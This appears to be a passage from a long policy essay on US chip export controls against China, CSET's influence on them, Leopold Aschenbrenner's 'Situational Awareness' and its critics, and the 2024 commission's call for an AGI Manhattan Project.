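The US government was restricting China's access to chips long before CSET opened. The TaihuLight case dates from the Obama years. By 2019 the United States required licences for lithography equipment at 45 nanometres and below, although Khan noted that officials often granted them. In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball credits Trump with identifying chipmaking equipment as a problem in 2019. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government declined to renew a licence for the country's most advanced lithography machine. Khan and Flynn praised that decision in April 2020 as a "commendable start", so the policy they wanted was already partly under way.

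The House Foreign Affairs Committee, where Michael McCaul was the senior Republican, was also considering new chip export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (October 2020). The Commerce Department had recently begun a broad review of technology exports to China. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* notes that the United States was tightening controls both on finished chips and on what China needs to make them.

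The national security commission, a body outside the AI safety community, also supported chip export controls. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its final report asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt a policy of presumptive denial of export licenses for advanced chipmaking tools. It also recommended an official policy of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* describes this as a longstanding practice of US regulators.

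Matheny was a member of the commission, so it is only partly independent evidence of other causes. Its equipment proposal closely resembles the one Khan had published two months earlier. The shared wording proves little, because "presumptive denial" is a standard term that the Commerce Department was already applying to companies such as Huawei. Commenters on Davis's article disagreed over whether Schmidt was a longtermist. One argued that he saw AI much as earlier officials saw the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should develop first. Many people in Washington held that view independently of effective altruism.

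Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) offers another explanation for hostility to China. It presents the contest with China as a story that shields Silicon Valley from regulation. This may explain much of the industry's lobbying against safety rules, but it doesn't explain the chip controls well, because they cut Nvidia and the equipment makers off from some of their best customers.

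CSET's wider work also fits badly with the picture of a group stirring up fear of China. CSET sometimes told officials that they were overestimating their rival. In *Dewey Murdick’s Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, Murdick said that the United States still had "a large lead" in AI chips, algorithms and other core technologies. In some of its earliest research, CSET argued that skilled immigration strengthened national security, at a time when many officials saw foreign scientists mainly as a spying risk. CSET researchers also questioned the 2022 policy after it took effect, and Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan did so in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*. These positions are compatible with support for equipment controls, since an analyst can believe that China is behind and still want to keep it there.

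### Toner on the purpose of the controls

Toner, then CSET's interim executive director, gave her own account in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. According to the podcast's summary of her views, CSET influenced the analysis behind the controls, and she considers the original case, for restricting equipment, strategically sound because equipment is a true choke point. She thinks the government carried out the equipment restrictions badly and wrongly shifted its attention to the chips themselves.

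Toner has an interest in this version, since it credits CSET with the part of the policy she likes. But Flynn drew the same distinction between equipment and chips in February 2020, so Toner did not invent it after the October 2022 rules to protect CSET's reputation. "Shifted" is less accurate, because those rules restricted both equipment and chips from the start.

More importantly, she told Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on what the controls are for. She thinks this is partly because hostility to China was one of the few things American politicians could agree on. A measure that hurt China could attract support from people who had never decided what it should achieve or how to tell whether it was working.

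The record from 2019 to 2022 supports her claim. Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying foreign chips so that democracies would have leverage, Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and the Commerce Department wrote about weapons and surveillance. These aims conflict in practice, because keeping China dependent requires American companies to keep selling it good chips, and those sales help Chinese developers catch up. The arguments over Nvidia's sales in 2025 and 2026 were about the same conflict.

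Toner also doubts that "race" accurately describes what the two countries are doing. A race has a finish line, and coming second in AI would be worthless only if the first country to build self-improving systems pulled permanently ahead. She thinks it is unclear whether this will happen and that a long competition is at least as plausible. She defends a control on China's chip industry without accepting the race framing, a position that Jacobin's account hardly allows for.

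### How much influence CSET had

CSET almost certainly helped shape the equipment controls. Its researchers worked out in detail which machines mattered and which countries sold them, and some of its former staff were in the White House when the administration wrote the rules. Toner and the forum commenter, neither of them hostile to CSET, accept that it had influence.

The claim that CSET "carefully directed" the whole policy is much weaker, and the chip rules are the main reason to doubt it. Khan may have changed his mind about commercial sales once he was in government, or his superiors may have overruled him. The National Security Council's internal papers would probably show which happened, but they are not public. Other officials also worked on technology controls, including Chris McGuire, who told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that he had helped develop export control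 policy at the White House.

Some tightening was likely even without CSET, given what the Trump administration, Congress and the Commerce Department were already doing by 2020. CSET probably influenced what the controls targeted more than the decision to impose them. Without its research, officials might have relied longer on blacklisting individual companies, or taken longer to see how much chipmaking depended on a few Dutch and Japanese machines.

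It is harder still to show that longtermism was the motive. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove Biden's policy of containing China, but also says that key officials became much more concerned after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the rules. Matheny may well have had AI's long-term risks in mind from the beginning, but he did not need to convince his colleagues of them because the military case was enough.

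Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly in the hope that it would steer officials away from the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. Less than four years later, the White House had made the largest possible lead its goal, and CSET's research on choke points had helped show how to pursue it.

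## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and its critics

The Commerce Department justified the 2022 chip controls by pointing to weapons and surveillance. In "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays released on 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a different case for staying ahead of China. His case depends almost entirely on AI soon becoming much smarter than people. His critics within effective altruism mostly shared his fear of advanced AI, and many of them thought he had made the danger worse.

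### The author and his dismissal from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner came to AI through effective altruism. He had worked at the FTX Future Fund, which gave money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried to longtermist projects until his exchange collapsed in November 2022. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) describes himself as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI and mentions that he bet heavily on Nvidia in early 2023. He therefore stood to gain if investors came to share his forecasts.

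Aschenbrenner's quarrel with OpenAI was partly about China. In a podcast interview released with the essays, he said he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or research secrets. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that he received a formal warning after taking these concerns to the board, and that OpenAI later told him they were a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denies.

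OpenAI denied that the memo led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes the company as saying that it appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". The memo followed a 2023 breach, which OpenAI did not report to the FBI at the time. In the rest of the statement, published in The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, the company disputed his description of its security and said that it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. Both sides agree that he raised the concerns, but the public record doesn't show whether they led to his dismissal.

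### The argument in six steps

Aschenbrenner's case about China is spread over several essays. It comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will match human experts by about 2027, and superintelligence will follow before the end of the decade.
2. Whoever gets superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
3. China will compete for it, and can catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing American research.
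4. A dictatorship with superintelligence could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
5. Making superintelligence safe will take extra time, which only a country with a clear lead can afford.
6. The US government should therefore run a secured national effort, which Aschenbrenner calls "The Project".

Aschenbrenner says in *IV. The Project* that his main claim, that the government will take over whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls The Project the only sane option, and in *The Free World Must Prevail* he writes that "the United States must win". Most readers understandably took the essays as a recommendation.

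Aschenbrenner recommends racing first and slowing down later. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he calls this outlook "AGI Realism" and contrasts it with two groups he considers unserious. In his view, "doomers" want an indefinite pause and ignore the threat from dictatorships, while the most enthusiastic accelerationists deny that AI is dangerous at all.

### Timing and military advantage

Aschenbrenner extrapolates a trend to forecast that AGI is close. He measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and counts it in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this Aschenbrenner's signature method. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, better algorithms alone add about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same chips do roughly three times as much. Once AI systems can do AI research,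 he expects a hundred million of them to fit a decade of progress into a year.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner concedes that "the error bars will be very large" and offers his dates as the most likely scenario. If AGI arrived ten years later than he predicts, there would be less reason to rush and more time to negotiate with China, but his claims about what superintelligence could do would not change.

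Those claims are more speculative. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and says that people who favour racing usually rely on the idea without using the term. Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the idea is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least as large as the American-led coalition's. The coalition, whose technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

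Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent AI researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years might be worth as much as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He expects such a lead to defeat nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find hidden submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

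One reader pointed out that drones that small could not carry enough battery power to do much. Technological superiority also decides wars less reliably than the Gulf War suggests. The United States had an enormous technological advantage in Afghanistan and still withdrew, because governments rarely commit everything they have to a war. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that he is describing great powers fighting for survival, and that neither side would hold back.

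That answer leads to a worse problem, which the EA Forum user GideonF raised in July 2024 in a long critique, *Against Aschenbrenner*. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack while it still can. The United States could avoid provoking such an attack only by becoming able to disarm China before China noticed, and GideonF doubts that anyone could hide a project that large. If China were that unaware, the United States would have little need to race against it.

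Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, hoping to head off a desperate attack. But China's reason to attack would be strongest then, so the offer would have to come earlier, and Chinese leaders would have to believe it.

### China's chips, power plants and spies

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could still compete in AI despite export controls, although many Americans thought otherwise. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost only two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance. He thought China could afford the difference because manufacturing the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. He expected electricity to limit the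 largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

He still praised the chip controls as "incredibly prescient", but complained that Washington was guarding hardware while the companies left their research, which he considered more valuable, unprotected. In *Lock Down the Labs* he guesses that the controls triple what computing power costs a Chinese developer, and that American laboratories are leaking research worth about as much. He thinks that within a few years their secrets could be worth as much as having a data centre 10 to 100 times larger, and that an insider could explain the essentials in an hour's phone call.

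Aschenbrenner worried even more about the theft of a finished model. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, the numbers that make up the model, it could start its own burst of AI-driven progress. He thought the companies were nowhere near ready to prevent this. Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 might stop a determined major state. An engineer accused of stealing Google's AI code had evaded detection by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDFs.

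Another forum critic complained that the essays treat Chinese researchers as if they can only copy. That is a little unfair, since Aschenbrenner says Chinese teams can train large models. But he also says they had produced none of the recent breakthroughs, and his plan depends on this continuing. If Chinese researchers can make the key discoveries themselves, locking down American laboratories protects much less of the lead.

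Tighter security also has a drawback for people worried about AI. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI companies are a long way from keeping out state spies, but expects that fixing this would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. Aschenbrenner defends a slowdown on grounds of national advantage. He argues that a single company won't accept a 10% slowdown that its competitors avoid, but the country is better off advancing at 90% of full speed and keeping the results than having rivals steal everything. This is a persuasive argument about protecting the lead, but it doesn't address what happens to safety research that depends on outsiders being able to examine the models.

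Better security has the widest support of all Aschenbrenner's proposals. GideonF endorses stronger cyber-security and limits on the spread of model weights, if they come through ordinary politics. The talk *Security* describes a task force of around 40 people from across the industry who want to make the highest level of protection available to American laboratories within three years.

### A permanent dictatorship

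Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner fears that AI would remove this weakness. Robots could do the policing, software could assess every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection, and neither would ever join a coup. He cites the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the deaths under Mao, the detention of about a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, but says he doesn't know the Party's intentions.

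Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because "I don't know what the right values are" and because free societies can correct their mistakes. He denies that his argument depends on American values being better. A moral cosmopolitan can accept his reasoning, since it gives American interests no extra weight.

An American president with an army of obedient machines would be dangerous too. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He relies on the courts, Congress and the military's tradition of refusing illegal orders. He also wants the Senate to confirm The Project's senior officials and democratic allies to take part as a further check. Some of these safeguards would survive, but the refusal of illegal orders would not, because it depends on human soldiers, whom he expects machines to replace. His best remaining argument is that the United States starts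 with more checks on its leaders than China does. Whether that makes American leadership better for the world is a separate moral question.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

This premise connects Aschenbrenner's hawkishness to AI safety. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States pause AI development for six months at a critical moment, or devote much of its computing power to alignment research. If its lead were only two months, it could do neither, and it would rush through the most dangerous period for fear of China.

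Aschenbrenner calls an AI treaty "fanciful" and contrasts it with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. In AI, a government that secretly broke an agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would have the United States negotiate only from a position of victory. It would promise other states, including China, not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up their own projects. He models this offer on the Atoms for Peace programme and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

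GideonF doubts that a government would use its lead in this way. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. Leaders who have told themselves that national survival depends on AI supremacy will find reasons to keep going. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point. He imagines officials who want to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety results and then learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead, but he doesn't say what they should do.

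One possible reply is to write the stopping rules in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes fixed risk thresholds that would halt development, protection for dissenting staff, and emergency pauses that either the leadership or the technical staff could trigger. It also recommends that the project keep the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence turns bad. These rules would make a pause more likely, but probably only if the president could not waive them when China seemed close.

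GideonF also accuses Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning, saying that he rejects a pause because America must lead and then supports his outlook by saying that a pause would not work. The accusation fits *V. Parting Thoughts*, which dismisses a pause in a few words, but GideonF overlooks *The Free World Must Prevail*, where Aschenbrenner argues that cheating would be easy and decisive.

GideonF replies that, by Aschenbrenner's own figures, superintelligence requires data centres so expensive that only a few actors could attempt it, and that these would be difficult to conceal. Negotiators would also be discussing a weapon that nobody has yet, whereas the United States already had the atomic bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan in 1946. The Soviet Union would not forgo a bomb while its rival kept one. The disagreement is largely about whether inspectors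 could find a hidden project in time.

The value of an American lead also depends on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner calls the safety problems "manageable" and thinks in terms of a few extra months for safety work. MIRI researchers, who propose a halt that might last for decades, would presumably consider even a two-year lead far too short. If they are right, winning the race would not provide the safety benefit Aschenbrenner expects from it.

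### A government project

Aschenbrenner expected The Project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts or work as defence contractors, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compares leaving the work to private companies to having "developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise", and argues that only a state can vet staff, jail people who leak secrets and defend data centres against attack, and that no chief executive should control such a weapon.

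A secure project would be difficult to build on his schedule. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites his essays and agrees that China could be a genuine competitor, warns that data centres built from existing components might contain Chinese "trojan horses". Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips happens in Taiwan. The government could start soon with parts it can't trust or wait for safer ones.

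Aschenbrenner predicts that officials will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as they were with the atomic bomb and Covid. He argues that leaving superintelligence to commercial rivals would still be worse, since competition could push each of them to neglect safety. A single project would end the race between American companies, but it might well intensify the one with China.

### Securing the nation or securing humanity

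*Against Aschenbrenner* goes beyond the essays' individual premises and criticises how they frame the danger. GideonF starts from securitisation theory, a school in international relations which holds that threats become matters of "security" partly through what people say about them. When someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, and the audience agrees, measures that normal politics would forbid become acceptable. In GideonF's example, pollution from a power station near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, but nobody would expect that country to bomb the station. If a missile killed five people in the same country, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility.

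The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers that threaten everyone. His 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto examined ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. According to GideonF's summary, each danger was described both as a threat to humanity, which favoured joint restraint, and as a threat to the nation, which favoured military strength and staying ahead. The national description had prevailed in the cases where the great powers failed to deal with the danger adequately. Joint restraint did better, at least partly, over the ozone hole and biological weapons.

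GideonF places Aschenbrenner firmly on the side of national interests. By GideonF's count, "national security" appears 31 times in the essays and "humanity" six times, and three of the seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China. Aschenbrenner says he worries most that China or another adversary will steal an automated researcher. GideonF takes this as a sign that Aschenbrenner sees China, more than superintelligence itself, as the threat.

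The word counts are a crude measure, because an author can use "national security" often while caring about everyone. Sears's pattern is more serious evidence, but it also has weaknesses. His definition of failure includes an inadequate response by states, so some of the link between failure and danger is true by definition, and GideonF later admitted wording this part badly. Bitter rivalry might also cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Governments also gave up far less by banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer than they might by giving up superintelligence.

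One commenter asked what alternative remained if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity was likely to succeed. The commenter was starting to agree with Aschenbrenner because national security officials might persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. GideonF replied that pessimism about a pause is no reason to back the approach with the worst record, since ordinary regulation is also an option.

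The two framings can coexist to some degree. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about the US Department of Defense, describes a race with China for economic and military supremacy and a separate race by humanity to cope with superintelligence. The speaker wants America to dominate the first without causing disaster in the second, and warns that confusing them "invites catastrophe". Aschenbrenner would probably agree with this aim, but his critics object that the same officials would be running both races.

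### The self-fulfilling prophecy

GideonF also argues that Aschenbrenner's predictions could help bring about the future they describe. If someone who knows the AI industry tells Washington that China will race and that the winner will take everything, officials might respond with a crash programme. Beijing could then see the programme and start its own, making the warning come true even if China had no such plans when it was issued. The objection is strongest if China was not already racing in 2024, but that is disputed.

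Aschenbrenner's best defence is that he is not creating the pressures he describes. If advanced AI has such military value, officials in both countries will notice without his help, and a warning two years ahead gives them time to improve security and plan for safety. "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better," he writes. The weak point in this defence is the assumption that the project is inevitable. GideonF argues that The Project would cost so much that it could happen only if leaders accepted that national survival required it, and Aschenbrenner tries to convince them of that in the essays.

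"Situational Awareness" can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if someone important believes it, and its influence is hard to measure. GideonF answers that the essays are either influential, and therefore dangerous, or irrelevant. An anonymous scholar whom GideonF consulted said more bluntly that Aschenbrenner "had a choice between making a large impact and making a positive one."

### Readers who accepted the forecasts and disliked the tone

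Some of the sharpest complaints came from people who largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about AI. One reader, commenting in the discussion alongside *Against Aschenbrenner*, accepted much of his analysis and was using it to plan for the future, but had "a pretty strong allergic reaction" to how he wrote. The reader objected to the suggestion that a small elite understood what was coming and had already made money from it, to the word "inevitable", and to the essays' sign-off, "See you in the desert, friends". The reader also thought the praise on launch day looked coordinated, and felt that it was all designed to spread a story until it came true.

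The same reader thought that the AI safety community had changed, and suggested that in 2016 an author who published something like this might have lost invitations to speak at effective altruism conferences. This was one person's memory, and the reader asked others to say if theirs differed. Another commenter replied that most of the disputed statements were factual claims, and that anyone who thought them false should explain why. That is reasonable, but a true claim about who belongs to an inner circle is not evidence that its members are right.

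Other forum readers called the essays nationalist. They probably had most reason to dislike the line "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." One critic thought the geopolitics relied more on feeling than on argument, noted that Europe hardly appears, and warned that this would alienate researchers in other countries. The warning had practical importance because most effective altruists who answer the EA Survey live outside the United States.

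GideonF recognises that "nationalist" isn't quite the right word for Aschenbrenner's ethics. Aschenbrenner seems to think that an American victory would protect people everywhere, and GideonF compares this view with other creeds, such as liberalism and communism, that hope to improve the world for everyone. But GideonF worries that it looks the same as nationalism in practice, because Aschenbrenner hopes to persuade officials whose job is to protect the United States.

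### The China forecasts in late 2026

| Forecast in June 2024 | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| China can stay competitive in AI | Right so far |
| American laboratories will leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months | The deadline has passed, with no public confirmation |
| The Chinese government will make an all-out effort to build AGI | Disputed |
| The US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, and companies still run the leading efforts |
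| An early arms control treaty is unrealistic | No treaty, but the two governments have agreed to talks |
| A lead in superintelligence will be militarily decisive | Untested |

Aschenbrenner's warning against dismissing China has held up best. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* finds that Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, at a fraction of the cost. The speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* went further, saying that China's recent breakthroughs had "erased our lead".

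This success creates a problem for the rest of his argument. He wanted a lead of about two years so that the United States could slow down for safety, and a gap of a few months is close to the situation he considered most dangerous. AI Frontiers concludes that a lasting, decisive American advantage is unlikely. If so, either the race can't provide the time he hoped for, or Washington would have to hold China back far more aggressively.

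The forecast about leaks is harder to judge, because Chinese intelligence would not announce a successful theft and a company might not know about one. Strong Chinese models don't prove theft, since their developers could have learned from published research, trained on the answers of American models or made the discoveries themselves. But Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The gap is now months, so either important secrets leaked or he overestimated the lead that secrecy could preserve.

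There is little sign so far of The Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes Stargate, a plan for huge data centres in the United States, as a step towards it, and puts the promised yearly investment at roughly the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. But private companies lead Stargate, and nobody has merged the laboratories under government command. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China also fits badly with a government that believes AI will decide its survival.

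Aschenbrenner has been right that no treaty would come early. He did not foresee that Washington and Beijing would agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, before either had clearly won, though talks are far from the binding limits he called fanciful. His largest claims can't be scored yet. Dubach, who checked the forecasts against evidence up to May 2026, observes that they all converge on a single decisive event, which has not happened.

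## The 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the quarrel over responsibility

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its yearly recommendations. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier. Many effective altruists were appalled, and some wondered whether their movement had helped cause the recommendation.

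### What the commission asked for

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which followed six hearings with 59 witnesses and made 32 recommendations. The commissioners chose ten as the most important and listed the one on AGI first.

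The short proposal would have Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation sets no budget and includes nothing on safety testing, alignment or what the United States should do with AGI once it has it.

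Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, defended the idea in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Kuiken said the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. This arrangement is much looser than Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted researchers to work on a secure site under government control, and he valued a lead partly because it would allow more time for safety.

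When the interviewer asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" and said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". His preference about which government should control AGI did not answer the question of whether any government could.

### The evidence about China

The supporting chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), cites China's 2017 state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, an "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy, and an estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. But it puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, with each country holding some advantages in data. It also cites an estimate that Chinese firms were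 about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

None of this is evidence that China was trying to build AGI. A journalist who searched the full report found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommends that America build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist also pointed out that the 2017 plan's target for 2030, an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, looks like ordinary industrial growth.

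The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes a secret discovery less likely. He told Axios that when he pitched the idea to his colleagues, he argued that they should assume China might surprise them at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This precautionary argument doesn't depend on evidence of a Chinese project.

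The precaution had some merit, because by the time of the interview the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had startled Washington with the quality of its models. But assuming the worst would justify a crash programme whatever China was doing, and it leaves out the possibility that an American programme would prompt China to start its own. One commenter on the EA Forum thought Beijing was probably deciding at that moment whether to race, partly by watching American intentions.

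### The factual errors

Critics also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The commission's chapter says that OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3" surprised China's AI industry in late 2022. No such product existed. ChatGPT is a chatbot that ran at launch on a model called GPT-3.5. According to the journalist, the report also confuses the chatbot with the underlying models when comparing their performance, calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and says that generative models "transmit algorithms" into text and images.

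The Forum commenter thought these complaints were beside the point, because a person can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. The journalist replied that a commission calling for a militarised race should have had at least one reader who knew that ChatGPT-3 didn't exist. Both have a point, since the errors are poor evidence about China's intentions but suggest that few AI specialists checked the text.

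The commission's proposal mistakenly defines AGI in two different ways in the same sentence, as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A machine could meet the first definition without meeting the second, so Congress would not know which it was paying for or when the project had succeeded.

A year later, the commission had turned to other priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a recommendation for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with quantum technology.

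### Did effective altruists cause it?

The argument over blame began the same day in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), a page for short remarks that Ben West, a former moderator of the EA Forum, had opened there in 2021. West wrote that he used to find it "a bit silly and self important" to avoid discussing AI's power for fear of setting off an arms race, because defence officials would never listen to "random internet charity nerds". He now thought they were listening, and cited "Situational Awareness" as his example. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that this one act might be harmful enough to make effective altruism's total impact negative. Another commenter described spending the whole day in tears.

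David Mathers asked how anyone knew that Aschenbrenner had influenced the commission. He searched the report for Aschenbrenner's name and did not find it. Kuiken has since claimed the idea as his own contribution, without explaining where he got it. The commission finished its research in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, so a commissioner could easily have read them. The evidence for Aschenbrenner's influence is that timing and the similarity between the two proposals.

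Michael Dickens checked the list of witnesses for a more direct route. The only organisation he found with ties to effective altruism was CSET, which gave two testimonies. On a quick skim, neither clearly favoured or opposed a race. One of them, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, reviews investment in Chinese AI and the factors affecting its growth. Some of the CSET research that the commission cites casts doubt on Chinese claims, finding that Huawei's newest AI chip had improved less than advertised and that most of the state's investment funds fell short of their goals.

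Members also disagreed about whether Aschenbrenner counted as one of them. Mathers thought he obviously did, or had until very recently, because of his job at the FTX Future Fund. But Mathers doubted that this made other effective altruists responsible for everything Aschenbrenner did. A user called JWS saw little "connective tissue" between Aschenbrenner and themselves and asked who "we" were supposed to be.

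In a separate discussion of the report, one critic made a less personal version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. The critic wrote that the AI safety movement had spent years telling people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, and could hardly be surprised when some of them decided to build it first. Another participant asked whether the alternative was to lie. West ended up with a similar worry to the critic's. He suggested that outsiders pick up the movement's most contagious ideas, filter them through their existing beliefs, and arrive at something that most effective altruists would not endorse.

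### Habryka's claim about the policy world

Dickens argued that nearly all effective altruists working on AI safety thought arms races were bad, so the commission had either failed to listen to them or heard only what it wanted. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He had heard that "a substantial chunk" of the policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been "quite hawkish for many years", and that several leaders broadly agreed with "Situational Awareness" on China.

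Habryka acknowledged that this was hearsay. He told readers to take it with "a double-dose of salt" and put his own confidence at about 50/50. He warned that the rumours might have changed in the retelling, and that people can worry about China without supporting a Manhattan Project. He also named some senior people and asked them to set out their own positions. The rumour alone is not enough to attribute a view to any of them.

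Habryka was more confident in a second claim, which he put at about 80%. He said people had often cited the need to beat China to justify Anthropic's work on more capable models. He had heard this from many people, but it was still second-hand. Amodei's published essays are a far better guide to the company's position.

His conclusion was firmer than his evidence. He guessed that a "large-ish fraction" of effective altruists in policy would have pushed for something like the commission's proposal, or at least not resisted it much, and that the movement was therefore partly responsible. He cited the rumours, the export controls, which he called "a reasonable precursor to this report", and a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas, where many people worried about existential risk had expressed "very hawkish opinions". He later posted Jacobin's 2023 article on longtermists and the controls.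 The article seemed biased to him, but some of its basics matched what he had heard.

A user called Dicentra instead recalled that CSET was known for being "very anti-escalatory towards China", and that its early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. Effective altruists took part because they thought false fears in the security world were making an arms race more likely. Dicentra accepted that support for export controls was harder to classify. Habryka considered the controls "a pretty central example of hawkishness", but was grateful for Helen Toner's efforts to calm fears of China.

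Much of this disagreement comes from the word "hawkish". Dicentra thought some supporters of the controls liked them because they set China back without directly bringing the United States closer to AGI. On this account, they favoured denial but opposed acceleration, and the commission's proposal would have dismayed them. Habryka was asking whether people had wanted to dominate China or negotiate with it, and by that test denial and acceleration fall on the same side. An objection from the separate discussion partly supports him. One participant argued that the controls were a declaration of hostility and pushed the two economies apart, leaving both countries with less to lose from a race.

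### Why Washington staff might differ from forum members

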